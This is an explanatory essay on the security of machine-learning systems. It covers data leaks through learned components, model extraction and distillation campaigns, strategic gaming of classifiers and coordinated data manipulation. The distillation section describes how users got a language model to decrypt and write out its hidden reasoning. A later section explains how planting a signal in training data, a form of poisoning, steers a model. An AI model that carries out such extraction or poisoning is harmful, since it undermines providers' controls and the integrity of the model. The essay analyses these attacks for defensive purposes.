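A map drawn before the city adopted machine learning would lack some of these arrows, because training creates new data flows. *Learned Systems Security* (Schuster, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) offers a method for finding these flows. It studies databases and other software that use machine learning only to run faster. A database's model might guess where a record is stored, for example, and a bad guess delays the answer without changing it. One might expect these systems to be safe from attacks on models, because users never see a prediction and ordinary access control keeps them out of each other's data.

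In this method, the analyst first checks whether people who don't trust one another share the system, which information flows the learning adds, and whether the learning weakens any worst-case guarantee. The analyst then works out which known attacks each new flow or weakened guarantee would allow, and whether a real user could carry them out.

Schuster and colleagues tested the method by building three attacks. The first was on BAO, which Microsoft uses in production to choose how a database carries out queries. BAO learns from all users' recent queries, so a query it has met before tends to run faster. An attacker with an ordinary account can time a query and infer whether somebody else ran the same one recently. In the simulation, BAO learned from batches of 100 queries that either did or didn't include one of 167 complex target queries. For a quarter of the targets, when the attacker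 concluded that somebody had run the query, that conclusion was right more than 90 percent of the time, although the test caught only about a quarter of the cases in which somebody had. In a separate measurement with the learning switched off, the timing difference almost vanished. The simulated attacker knew the database's contents and how BAO worked, which is a lot to assume of an outsider. Access permissions correctly kept each user out of the others' data, but they didn't prevent this leak, because all users shared one optimizer that had learned from everyone's queries.

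The other two attacks target indexes, the part of a database that finds records. An index called ALEX is usually faster than older designs but sets no firm limit on the resources needed to add a record. A crafted series of additions used up the memory of a 16-gigabyte machine within seconds and of a 512-gigabyte server in about ten minutes. A rival index called PGM has firm limits that protect it from that kind of crash, but an attacker could still time their own searches to learn how other users' data is distributed. Schuster and colleagues conclude that any shared component that adapts to its users inevitably leaks some information.

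The same questions are useful for the invented city, even though its model determines a decision and not just a speed. Every owner and diner shares one model, so a review of one restaurant can now alter the weights and therefore every restaurant's score, which wasn't possible before the city had the model. The worst case is also worse, because a restaurant that stays below 70 may never be inspected, whereas inspectors following the old rota reached every restaurant within 50 weeks, whatever anyone wrote online. If the city kept 20 of its 100 weekly visits for a rota, inspectors would reach every restaurant within 250 weeks regardless of its reviews, though nearly five years is a long time to wait.

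### Why permission does not establish truth

Two formal models of access control from the 1970s show how far permissions can go. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed theirs for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer. Every person *s* and every file *o* has a secrecy level *L*, and the rules are

$$\text{read only if } L(s)\ge L(o),\qquad \text{write only if } L(s)\le L(o)$$

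The first rule of the Bell-LaPadula model keeps a person without clearance from reading a secret. The second prevents someone who has read a secret from copying it into a public file. Both rules allow a person with no clearance to add material to a top secret file, because doing so reveals nothing. The model protects only secrecy, so it does not stop people from filling a secret file with worthless material.

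Kenneth Biba turned the rules around in the mid-1970s to protect integrity. In Biba's model, the level *I* measures how far the organisation trusts a person or a file:

$$\text{read only if } I(s)\le I(o),\qquad \text{write only if } I(s)\ge I(o)$$

Now an untrusted person can't write to a trusted file, and a trusted program can't pick up errors by reading an untrusted one.

In the invented city, Bell-LaPadula rules would stop an employer from seeing the name of a cook who reports rats, and Biba rules would stop a diner from editing an inspection record. But the city trusts reviews less than inspection records, and under a strict reading of Biba, the program that directs the inspectors may not read reviews. In a looser version, which Biba also described, the program may read them, but its trust level then drops to theirs, and the inspectors end up acting on data the city has marked as doubtful.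 Organisations usually get round this by having somebody check incoming data and raise the trust level of what passes, so the security depends on that check.

Suppose the city promotes complaints to a higher level of trust when callers prove their identity. A rival gives a real name and address, passes the check, and reports rats that don't exist. The competitor's score rises from 66 to 71, and the inspectors go there. The caller had permission, the clerk recorded the call correctly, and nobody broke a rule of either model. The level of trust describes the caller's standing with the city and doesn't establish that the complaint is true.

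The problem can also arise without anyone lying. Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, points out that people expect a model to give correct predictions on inputs that nobody has vouched for. The example is a medical insurer's model that can sort applicants only into high risk of cancer, high risk of diabetes, or low risk. If the insurer submits the records of someone who is merely nearsighted, the model has to choose one of the three. The records are genuine and the insurer is entitled to submit them, but no one has checked whether the model is suited to classifying such an applicant.

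### Harm that does not begin with a break-in

Stalla-Bourdillon, Leong and colleagues (2019) describe a wider version of this gap in *Warning Signs*. They argue that older data protection rested largely on the assumption that harm begins with access. Security teams saw harm as starting when an intruder got into a dataset or network, while privacy teams saw it as starting when too many people could open a file, which led to misuse or sale. Both could therefore organise their work around controlling access.

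Machine learning undermines the assumption because a trained model can retain traces of its training data, and people who never open the data can recover some of it by querying the model. People can also change how a model behaves without touching its code. In an endnote, Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues narrow the claim, explaining that access "means something different" in machine learning, rather than simply being unnecessary. The narrower claim is easier to defend because someone who queries a model does have some access, though not to the files that the older rules protected.

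Membership inference, the simplest way to exploit this, means working out from a model's output whether a particular record was in its training data. Models are often more confident about examples they trained on, so an attacker submits somebody's record and looks for unusual confidence. If everyone in the training data had the same disease, a positive result indicates that this person had it too. *Warning Signs* also mentions a version that Cornell researchers built to help people find out whether a company had trained a model on their text.

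Model inversion goes further and uses the outputs to recreate the data itself. In the best-known experiment, by Matt Fredrikson and colleagues, the attacker had only a person's name and access to a facial recognition system that returned a confidence score. The attacker kept adjusting an image to raise the score for that name until it became a recognisable picture of the person's face. In another study, researchers used a model that recommended drug doses to predict patients' genetic markers.

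Model extraction, rebuilding the model from its answers, takes surprisingly few queries when the model is simple. Suppose that the invented city used a plain sum, in which *c* is the number of complaints and *r* is the number of reviews that mention illness:

$$\text{score}=b+w_1c+w_2r$$

Suppose also that the city let owners test imaginary cases on its website. An owner who enters no complaints and no such reviews gets a score of 40. One complaint alone gives 46, and one review alone gives 43. After these three queries, the owner knows that *b* is 40, that a complaint adds 6 and that a review adds 3. An owner with three complaints and four reviews can then calculate that their score is exactly 70 and that one fewer review would avoid the visit. Most real models contain far more numbers and don't simply add them up, so copying one takes many more queries. According to *A Systematic Survey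 of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), attackers reduce the number of queries by using each answer to choose the next query.

A copy also helps with other attacks, because the thief can test thousands of altered inputs on it in private. Papernot notes that inputs that fool the copy are likely to fool the original, since different models tend to make the same mistakes. Keeping the model's weights secret therefore gives limited protection if strangers can query the model freely.

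In the invented city, the same three numbers could let a restaurant owner work out that the cook complained. The owner checks the restaurant's real score every day and sees it rise from 58 to 64 on the morning after an argument in the kitchen. The reviews are public and none is new, so the extra 6 points must come from one complaint. The owner now has a good idea who called, even though the complaint file stayed locked.

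*Warning Signs* describes a harm that restricting access to the training data could not prevent. Researchers had built a model that detects anxiety and depression in children from the sound of their voices. Anyone who has such a model can use it to draw conclusions about a child who was never in the study. The report's general point is that protecting only the people in the training data leaves out everyone else the model might be used on.

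### False accounts and resold accounts

Until recently, most of the evidence for extraction came from laboratory experiments. In 2026 the companies that make the largest language models began to publish accounts of real cases, which they call distillation attacks. Distillation means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies legitimately distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Distilling somebody else's model is a form of extraction that copies its abilities without recovering its weights.

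Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of them. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' ordinary requests. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place.

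Rules about what each account may do are weak against someone who controls many accounts. Suppose a provider allows each account 1,000 queries a day. Someone with 500 accounts can send 500,000 queries a day and collect 16 million answers in 32 days. To limit that person to 1,000 queries a day in total, the provider would have to allow each account only two, which would make the service useless to honest customers.

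The companies' figures suggest that many of these accounts would never have reached a limit. Anthropic's totals come to roughly 700 exchanges per account over the whole of the campaigns, which is less than the invented provider allows in one day. This average hides large differences, since Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges went through only hundreds of accounts. In a more extreme episode, OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, according to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026). That is an average of four prompts each over two days, so even a limit of two a day would barely have interfered.

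Those users wanted the model's reasoning, the text it produces before it answers. OpenAI shows customers only a summary and keeps the full text encrypted. The users copied the encrypted text from one conversation into another and asked the model to decrypt it and write it out. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* stresses that they worked through interactions with the model, without breaking encryption or compromising a database. That is true, but the access rules also had an ordinary fault, because the system should have refused to decrypt text from a different conversation. OpenAI closed this route with a better restriction, but 15,000 suspicious users had appeared by the time it stopped the campaign on 28 July.

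The US government made the same accusation more broadly in September. The joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) names six companies and describes their methods: resellers known as "transfer stations", premium subscriptions that whole teams share, and software that switches to another route when a provider blocks one. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes such resellers working in a Beijing office building. They advertise openly on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram, take payment in yuan, and forward each request through accounts registered abroad.

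The accusers all have interests in the matter. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they name, and Anthropic uses its account to argue for limits on chip exports. Johnson notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for linking its campaign to Moonshot. In their advisory, the agencies say DeepSeek copied from a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later, in August and September 2025. The claims about who was behind each campaign, and how much they gained, are therefore less reliable than the claims about method. The companies and the agencies agree on the method, and the resellers' own advertisements support them by showing that anyone willing to pay can get a large number of accounts.

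### The case for limiting what a model reveals

There is still a good case for access restrictions. *Warning Signs* itself ranks limits on access to a model's output, together with ways to detect abuse of that access, among the simplest and most effective practical measures. Most of the attacks it describes need answers from the model, so an attacker has less to work with if the model gives fewer or less detailed answers.

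OpenAI's later work supports this. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes how the company combines model training, detection and enforcement. OpenAI trained copies of one student model on different material, according to 新智元's Chinese news report *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). Some learned from a stronger model's full reasoning, and the others from the summaries and final answers that customers see. The copies trained on the full reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests, so withholding it reduces what a copier gains. OpenAI also made the reasoning harder to extract. In its internal tests, attempts succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra, a model from September, and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's Japanese report *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026).

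The fall is impressive, but it applies only to the hidden reasoning. Copiers can still buy the summaries and answers, as any customer can. The tests used six AI models as attackers, and human attackers who learn of the new defence may try other methods.

Papernot wrote in 2018 that it was unclear how anyone could tell exploratory queries from legitimate ones, and for a single query it still is. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Any customer might send that prompt, but it becomes suspicious when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Classic access control examines one request at a time, so it would allow them all. The companies now look for groups of accounts with shared payment methods or synchronised timing, and ban the whole group. 新智元 reports that OpenAI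 bans thousands of such accounts in some weeks and tens of thousands in others. The bans raise the copiers' costs, but new accounts are probably still easy to get, given how many are banned.

Stronger measures affect honest customers. The agencies advise companies to subtly alter the answers they give suspected copiers so that the copies turn out worse. If the detector wrongly flags a legitimate researcher, that researcher would then get worse answers without knowing it. Zhao and colleagues describe this conflict between protecting a model and keeping it useful as a critical difficulty for existing defences.

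Another reply is that some of the attacks work less well than their reputation suggests. Domingo-Ferrer (2025) argues in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* that a membership inference attack can give a certain answer only if the training data covers a whole population, which is rare. Otherwise, the record the attacker finds might belong to someone else with the same known details. And if the data does cover everybody, the attacker learns nothing from finding that someone is in it. The attacker could still hope to learn a private fact, such as an income, but only if everyone who matches the known details has a similar income. Domingo-Ferrer adds that an earlier review of many such attacks found none that was both reliable and practical to run against an accurate model that hadn't overfitted, meaning one that hadn't fitted its training examples so closely that it did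 badly on new ones.

Similarly, reconstructing a record by trying every possibility is as hard as guessing a random key with the same information content. A record with 64 bits of information has about 18 billion billion possibilities, so the attacker has to guess well or rely on the model having memorised the record.

Domingo-Ferrer argues convincingly that European regulators should stop treating the release of a model as if it were the release of the data. The argument is less reassuring for individuals, because it counts privacy as breached only when an attacker can be certain that someone is in the data. Suppose a hospital trains a model on a random tenth of a town's residents, and four residents share the age, job and postcode that an employer knows about Neil. Before the attack, the employer would put the chance that Neil is in the data at 10 percent. If the attack finds exactly one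 matching record, the chance rises to 25 percent. Neil can plausibly deny it, but a suspicious employer may not need proof. The risk is also uneven. Domingo-Ferrer observes that unusual records are easier to detect, and fairly objects that tests relying on them overstate the average risk, but patients with rare diseases have such records and so face a higher risk.

For such people there is a protection that doesn't depend on who is asking. Differential privacy adds random noise during training so that no single record makes much difference to the result. For a training method *M*, any two datasets *d* and *d′* that differ in one record, and any set of possible results *S*, it guarantees

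$$\Pr[M(d)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(d')\in S]$$

With *ε* at 0.1, any result is at most about 1.11 times as likely with someone's record included as without it. Domingo-Ferrer warns that adding enough noise for a meaningful level of privacy can reduce a model's accuracy by more than ten percent. An organisation with medical records may accept that loss, but one whose data is mostly public has less reason to.

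### What the invented city should restrict

Permissions can stop a rival from deleting a competitor's clean inspection, and an owner from opening the complaint file, as long as nobody with access helps them. The city should get these controls right first. *Warning Signs* covers only the new risks but acknowledges that the old ones still apply. A stolen complaint file would expose the cook far more surely than a jump in a score would.

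Restrictions mostly delay people who query the model. If the city's website told owners only whether a case scored 70 or more, an owner would need up to seven yes-or-no answers to pin down one score between 0 and 100. Working out the weights would take longer but would still be possible. The change would also hide the complaint that raised the restaurant's score from 58 to 64, but not one that raised it from 66 to 72. The city would do better to remove the test page, since owners don't need to try imaginary cases, and to give out no live scores. Owners would then have to learn from the inspectors' visits, which are few and slow.

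Restrictions on files or queries do not affect the friends who post positive reviews or the rival who falsely reports rats, because both use channels that the city has to keep open. The city could ignore reviews altogether, but it would then lose the reports of diners who really did fall ill.

Secrecy also makes it harder for owners to dispute a false complaint. After each visit, the city could tell the owner what the complaints alleged, leaving out anything that would identify the caller, and let the owner reply before the complaints count again.

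## Estimating how people will change their behaviour to change the prediction

The invented city knows who can influence a restaurant's score, but not how many will try. Before launch, it can make a first estimate from what an owner gains by avoiding a visit and what it costs to move the score by one point. The change may well be worth the cost to an owner two points above the cut-off, but usually not to one twenty points above it.

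### The price of a lower score

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, begin with the finding that children whose parents own many books tend to do well at school. A school could choose its pupils by counting books, but only until parents heard about it and filled their attics with books that nobody read. Hardt and colleagues treat such gaming as a contest between two players. Jury publishes a classifier, here a rule that accepts some people and rejects others. Contestant sees the rule and may then change the features it uses, at a cost. A Contestant who starts with features *x* moves to

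$$\Delta(x)=\arg\max_{y}\,\big[f(y)-c(x,y)\big]$$

where *f(y)* is 1 if the rule accepts someone with features *y* and −1 if it rejects them, and *c(x, y)* is the cost of changing from *x* to *y*. Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so Contestant moves only if some accepted position costs less than 2 to reach, and then takes the cheapest. Jury wants the rule that classifies the most people correctly after they have moved. Correctness depends on the original features, because unread books don't make a child a better pupil.

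For an owner in the invented city, acceptance means staying off the inspectors' list. An owner with a fairly clean kitchen would pay up to $600 to avoid a visit, which disrupts a lunch service and carries a small risk of failing. Twenty bought reviews cost $100 and lower a score by about 3 points, so each point costs about $33. The city raises this estimate to $50 to account for the owner's time and the chance that the review site deletes the reviews. At that rate, the owner would pay to lower the score by up to 12 points. Of the 100 restaurants that score 70 or more, 60 score less than 82 and can drop below the cut-off for less than $600. If they all did, the inspectors would have 40 restaurants left to visit.

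Jury moves the cut-off by the largest change in score that people can manage. With a cut-off of 58, a restaurant that really scores 70 would have to lose more than 12 points to get off the list, so all 100 of the original restaurants stay on it. But another 240 restaurants score between 58 and 70, so the list now has 340 names for 100 weekly visits. If the inspectors chose among them at random, they would reach about 29 of the original 100 and find about 12 of the 40 serious violations there, plus any violations in the other kitchens they visited.

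The city could instead raise the price of a point. Suppose it counts only reviews from diners whose payment the review site has confirmed, so each fake review requires buying a meal. At about $30 per review, a point costs $200 and the owner can afford only 3 points. Only restaurants scoring from 70 to just under 73 can now escape. If the 60 restaurants are evenly spread, 15 can escape, and the city doesn't have to add any restaurants to the list.

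The arithmetic is easy here because every point costs the same. Hardt and colleagues study a wider family of costs that they call separable, in which the cost of a move depends on the price of where a person ends up and the price of where they began:

$$c(x,y)=\max\{0,\;c_2(y)-c_1(x)\}$$

Going from 50 books to 100, for example, costs the price of the extra books. When costs are separable, an efficient method can get arbitrarily close to the best possible rule. For costs in general, finding even a nearly best rule is NP-hard, so no known method stays practical as the problem grows. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves a related result for the more modest goal of finding a rule that only has to beat those closest to it. Operators should therefore not expect to calculate an ideal defence when users can manipulate many features and the cost of changing one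 depends on the others.

Rough estimates of what it costs people to change their behaviour may be good enough. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They estimated how much revenue a spammer would lose by changing a message. Removing a link to malware, for instance, defeats the message's purpose. Even with large errors in the cost estimates and only a little gaming, their classifier was more accurate than a standard one. This is good evidence that the method tolerates such errors, but it doesn't show how spammers react in practice, because the reviews were real but the researchers assumed the spammers' reactions.

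### What a stricter rule costs honest people

In Hardt and colleagues' model, lowering the cut-off to 58 overfills the inspectors' list only at first. The 240 restaurants between 58 and 70 can all afford to get below 58, and if they do, the list shrinks back to the right 100. The rule therefore classifies everyone correctly only if 240 owners who were never meant to be on the list buy reviews to get off it. If their scores are evenly spread, they pay an average of $300 each, or $72,000 altogether, without making any kitchen cleaner.

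Jury's payoff leaves this money out because it counts only correct classifications. An operator considering a stricter rule should therefore separately estimate what honest people would have to spend to be treated as they were before. In the invented city, the estimate is $72,000, 240 needless visits, or a mix of the two.

The burden also falls unevenly. Suppose two clean restaurants both score 66. One has customers who post reviews readily, and its owner can lower the score for $50 a point. The other's customers rarely write online, and its owner would have to pay $100 a point. Getting below 58 costs the first owner a little over $400 and the second a little over $800. Avoiding an inspection is worth $600 to each of them, so the first pays and the second is inspected. An owner who refuses on principle to buy reviews is inspected too. The city meant to choose restaurants by hygiene, but its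 choice between these two would depend on their owners' costs and scruples.

Raising the price of a fake review to $200 a point spares the owners but moves some of the burden to diners who pay cash, whose reviews no longer count even if they really did fall ill. The city can reduce this harm by letting them report by telephone, as it already planned to do for the cook who reports rats.

### Faking a signal and earning one

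An owner can also lower a score by making the kitchen safer. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025), which compares mathematical models of gaming with answers from language models, calls a feature causal if changing it changes the outcome the operator cares about. By this definition, the cleanliness of a storeroom is causal, unlike praise that the owner has bought. The paper assumes that real improvement takes more effort than faking, which is usually true and explains why easy fakes are so damaging.

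Suppose that every $100 spent on pest control and cleaning lowers a restaurant's score by one point, because fewer customers complain. While fake reviews can lower the score for $50 a point, an owner who cares only about the score will buy them. If the city raises that cost to $200 a point, cleaning becomes cheaper, and spending $600 on it lowers the score by 6 points. Owners who score from 70 to just under 76 can then leave the list by cleaning, which is about 30 restaurants if they are evenly spread. Someone looking only at the scores would think 30 owners had escaped, although diners would be better off.

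*Strategic Feature Selection* (2026), like many earlier studies, assumes that manipulation doesn't change the true outcome. Under that assumption, it examines whether to drop the features that people can manipulate, which protects a model from gaming but throws away information. It gives the example of health insurance, where some payment systems pay insurers according to the diagnoses on record. An insurer can earn more by recording more diagnoses, even though its patients are no sicker. But if the system ignored diagnoses, it would have much less information about which insurers have the sickest patients.

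Before launch, the city can check whether a restaurant could improve its value on each feature without becoming safer. A restaurant could clearly get more cheerful reviews this way, but it could not get a clean inspection result unless the owner bribed the inspector. Complaints fall in between, because they drop when a kitchen becomes safer but also when the owner frightens staff out of complaining.

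### What repeated retraining can settle

So far the owners and the city have each moved once. In practice, the city will retrain its model on the reviews that owners have bought, and the owners will respond to the new model. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) is the standard account of this process. It calls a prediction performative if acting on it influences the outcome it was supposed to predict. For example, a bank may charge a borrower a high interest rate because it expects a default, and the high rate then makes the default more likely.

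They write *D(θ)* for the data that arise when an operator uses a model with weights *θ*. Ordinary machine learning measures a model's average error, or loss, on data that stay the same. Performative risk measures it on the data that the model itself brings about:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

Here *Z* is one case, with its features and outcome, and *ℓ* is the loss on it. Retraining takes the data produced under the current weights and finds the new weights that fit them best:

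$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\,\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

A model is performatively stable if this step returns the weights it started with. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a single stable model whenever

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

The number *ε* measures how far the data shift when the weights change by one unit. *γ* measures how sharply the loss curves upward around the best fit, and *β* measures how abruptly its slope can change when the weights or the data change. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most *εβ/γ*. If that factor is one half, a model that starts 8 units away is at most 4 units away after one retraining, 2 after two and 1 after three. Retraining therefore brings the model closer to the stable one if people react mildly enough to small changes in the model.

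If people react strongly to the predictions, repeated retraining may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues give a simple example where the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is one half or more, and 1 whenever it is less, so retraining alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever. Something similar could happen in the invented city. Reviews predict violations well at first, so the model gives them a large weight and owners start buying them. Bought reviews don't predict violations, so the next model gives reviews almost no weight. Owners then stop buying them, reviews become informative again, and the following model relies on them again.

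A stable model, one that retraining no longer changes, isn't always the most accurate, and the most accurate model isn't always desirable. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin. A feature *X* is either 1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability ½ + *θX*, and the true probability is ½ + *μX* + *εθX*, so a higher prediction makes heads more likely. With *μ* and *ε* both at 0.2, an operator who ignores this effect would choose a *θ* of 0.2. Retraining settles at 0.25, and performative risk, the average squared error once the prediction has affected the outcome, is lowest at 0.33. That error falls from 0.194 to 0.188 and then to 0.183 across the three models. The last model has the lowest error partly because it affects the outcome more, which makes the coin easier to predict. A bank that chose its model this way would be rewarded with lower prediction error for driving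 risky borrowers into default.

The condition is hard to use before launch because nobody knows *ε*. The city could try to measure it by giving reviews slightly more weight in one district and watching whether the reviews there change. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a survey of the field, points out that performative prediction assumes people's reactions are smooth, whereas other models describe what each person wants. This assumption helps an operator who doesn't know people's motives, but it also means that the city can't use the condition to find out who is paying for reviews. The weights might settle while the same 15 owners keep paying for reviews every month to get off the list.

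The proof also assumes that a given model produces the same data whenever the operator uses it. This assumption fails if owners need a year to discover that reviews affect the prediction, or if reviews become cheaper. With limited data, the guarantee requires *ε* to be less than half as large, and the number of examples it needs rises very quickly with the number of features, while the invented city gets only 100 new inspection results a week.

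### What a coordinated group can achieve

While an owner acting alone can change one restaurant's score, a group can try to change the model itself. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, study people who pool their data and agree on how each of them will alter it. They focus on online platforms, and in their experiments a language model predicts skills from freelancers' résumés. In one strategy, called planting a signal, each member puts the same unusual mark in the data the model reads and attaches the answer the group wants the model to learn. This closely resembles deliberate poisoning, though the members may be workers with a fair complaint.

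Success, *S*, is the probability that the trained model gives the group's chosen answer when the mark is present. Let *α* be the group's share of the training data and *ξ* the share of everyone else's data that already contains the mark. Let *Δ*, which is at most 1, be how far ordinary data favour another answer over the group's. If the platform's model fits its data perfectly, then

$$S\ge 1-\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\xi\,\Delta$$

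The model's prediction for a record with the mark depends on the weight of the group's records, *α*, relative to that of ordinary records that carry the mark, (1 − *α*)*ξ*. The group succeeds wherever its records outweigh the others, so a small group can succeed by choosing a mark that hardly anyone else uses. In the worst case, where *Δ* is 1, if one ordinary record in 1,000 contains the mark, a group with 1 percent of the data succeeds at least 90 percent of the time. A group with 0.2 percent succeeds at least half the time. If 5 percent of ordinary records contain the mark, the bound no longer guarantees the 1 percent group any success.

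Hardt and colleagues conclude that groups with an "exceedingly small" share of the data can exert significant control over a platform's algorithm. According to a summary on the website of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where some of them work, success grew rapidly with the share taking part. In the résumé experiments, however, nobody had to recruit freelancers, explain the plan to them or keep them from dropping out.

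Owners in the invented city would find this harder than the formula implies. Fifty owners run 1 percent of the restaurants, but they control only the reviews, and the inspectors supply the answers. If fifty clean restaurants with low scores asked their customers to mention "grandmother's lemon soup", no inspector would visit them and the phrase would never reach the training table. The group's influence therefore depends on its share of the inspections. Even if its restaurants were inspected, the group could change only the features, and *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) finds that feature-only strategies can fail when ordinary data strongly favour a different answer.

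Recent work has relaxed some of the original assumptions. *Sync or Sink* (2025) ran experiments in which members carried out the plan imperfectly, and found that mistakes in the answers did more damage than other mistakes. It advises organisers to weigh a larger group against a better coordinated one. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) calculates guarantees for two groups in a population of 2 million. The guarantees rose as more people joined overall, but where the groups' aims partly conflicted, one group could gain at the other's expense. The combined groups ranged from 200,000 to 1.8 million people, so these calculations are of little use to an operator concerned about fifty restaurant owners.

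*Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) considers a platform that trains with differential privacy. The noise should make a rare mark harder to learn, so the group needs more members. But the formal guarantee weakens quickly for people who act together. At *ε* = 0.1, fifty coordinated records can make a given result up to 148 times as likely, compared with 1.11 times for a single record. A platform that adopts differential privacy to protect its users' privacy should therefore not count it as a defence against organised groups.

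### A fraud with its accounts on paper

Manipulators seldom write down what they expect to gain, but Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, did. The US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), quotes an email that Smith sent to himself in October 2017. He had 52 cloud computing accounts, each running 20 bots that posed as listeners on music-streaming services. Each of the 1,040 bots could play about 636 songs a day. At half a cent a stream, he expected $3,307.20 a day, or about $1.2 million a year. One bot would earn about $95 a month, many times the price of a music subscription, and Smith paid even less per bot by signing them up for family plans.

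The streaming services set aside a share of their revenue for royalties and divide it in proportion to streams. A fake stream therefore takes money from other musicians and costs the service little. If 8 percent of streams were fake and nobody removed them, honest musicians would lose 8 percent of the royalties. Their losses, like those of the owners who score between 58 and 70, don't appear in the operator's accounts.

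Smith's behaviour fits the basic rule of strategic classification well. According to the indictment, he took in over $10 million and spent $1.3 million on cards to pay for bot accounts between about 2020 and 2023. He agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64, according to Help Net Security's *Fake AI songs streamed billions of times, netting fraudster $10 million*. He had other expenses, including payments to partners, but the gain clearly exceeded the cost.

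Smith's constraints changed over time, however. The services made it harder to stream one song many times, and generative AI then made it cheap to own many songs. In 2018 his distributor warned him about suspicious streams and later planned to remove his music. In December he told his partners, "We need to get a TON of songs fast". A billion streams of one song would attract attention, but spread over tens of thousands of songs they might not. Smith's own catalogue was far too small, so he signed a contract with an AI music company for between 1,000 and 10,000 songs a month, paying $2,000 a month or 15 percent of the revenue, whichever was greater.

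A defender who relied on the 2017 figures would have greatly underestimated Smith's streaming a few years later. Those figures imply about 20 million streams a month, but his bots produced 80.9 million in one month of 2023, according to WSOC-TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026). In February 2024, Smith boasted of over 4 billion streams and $12 million since 2019, which is about 0.3 cents per stream rather than the half cent he had planned on.

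Smith also did not know the rule he was trying to beat, whereas Hardt and colleagues' Contestant does. He learned what the services were looking for from takedowns and warnings, and adjusted. In May 2019 he wrote that a song with too many streams "comes down". He pleaded guilty in March 2026 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud and received 18 months in prison in October, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). Cooke's *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (2026) reports that prosecutors had wanted closer to four years. Someone deciding in 2018 whether to continue would probably have given little weight to a sentence eight years away.

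The streaming company Deezer (2026) classified 8 percent of all its streams in 2025 as fraudulent. For tracks made entirely with AI, the share reached 85 percent in some months. Those tracks made up only 1 to 3 percent of streams, so they account for at most about 2.6 of the 8 percentage points, and most of the fraud Deezer found must have involved other music. The number of AI tracks is still rising fast, and they passed half of Deezer's new uploads in June 2026, at about 90,000 a day (The Next Web, 2026). Deezer counts only the fraud it detects, and because it sells its tool for detecting AI music, it benefits if the problem looks large.

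Deezer reduces the gain from fake streams as well as raising their cost. It pays no royalties on streams it identifies as fraudulent, and it keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations. Smith's bot accounts cost very roughly 13 cents for each dollar of royalties, so services would have had to withhold up to 87 percent of the money to make the accounts unprofitable. His other expenses would lower that figure, but catching half of the fake streams would probably not have stopped him.

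### Drivers who ordered rides for one another

There is much less evidence about coordination among platform workers. *Data Justice Stories* (2022), a collection of case studies, describes ride-hailing drivers in India and Nigeria whose companies suddenly cut their incentive payments. To earn what remained, a driver had to complete a certain number of rides each day. Drivers faked their location with apps and used extra phones and SIM cards to order rides for their friends. The case study doesn't report how many drivers were involved, what they earned or how the companies responded.

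These drivers were a collective in the ordinary sense, but they didn't need to retrain anything. They raised a count that the company already used to decide who got paid, so their tactic was closer to the restaurant owner buying reviews than to the freelancers planting a signal. Cooperating made this easier, since a driver with several friends needs fewer fake identities. A defender who considers only one person acting alone will therefore overestimate the difficulty of manipulation wherever people know and trust each other. According to the same collection, app-based workers in Indonesia had formed such networks around shared languages and home regions, though mainly to help each other and share knowledge.

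The companies could also be seen as gaming the drivers. They had cut the payments abruptly after becoming near-monopolies, when many drivers had no good alternative. If a company only made fake rides harder to order, it would stop the manipulation without addressing why drivers did it.

### A second estimate for the restaurants

The city's first estimate assumed that all owners were careful buyers with the same $600 at stake. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) cites two 2025 studies as evidence that people who manipulate predictions depart substantially from the rational model, and proposes a replacement that draws on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses. In the invented city, the differences between owners matter at least as much as these departures. A failed inspection costs $8,000, so an owner who expects to fail will pay far more than $600 to avoid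 one.

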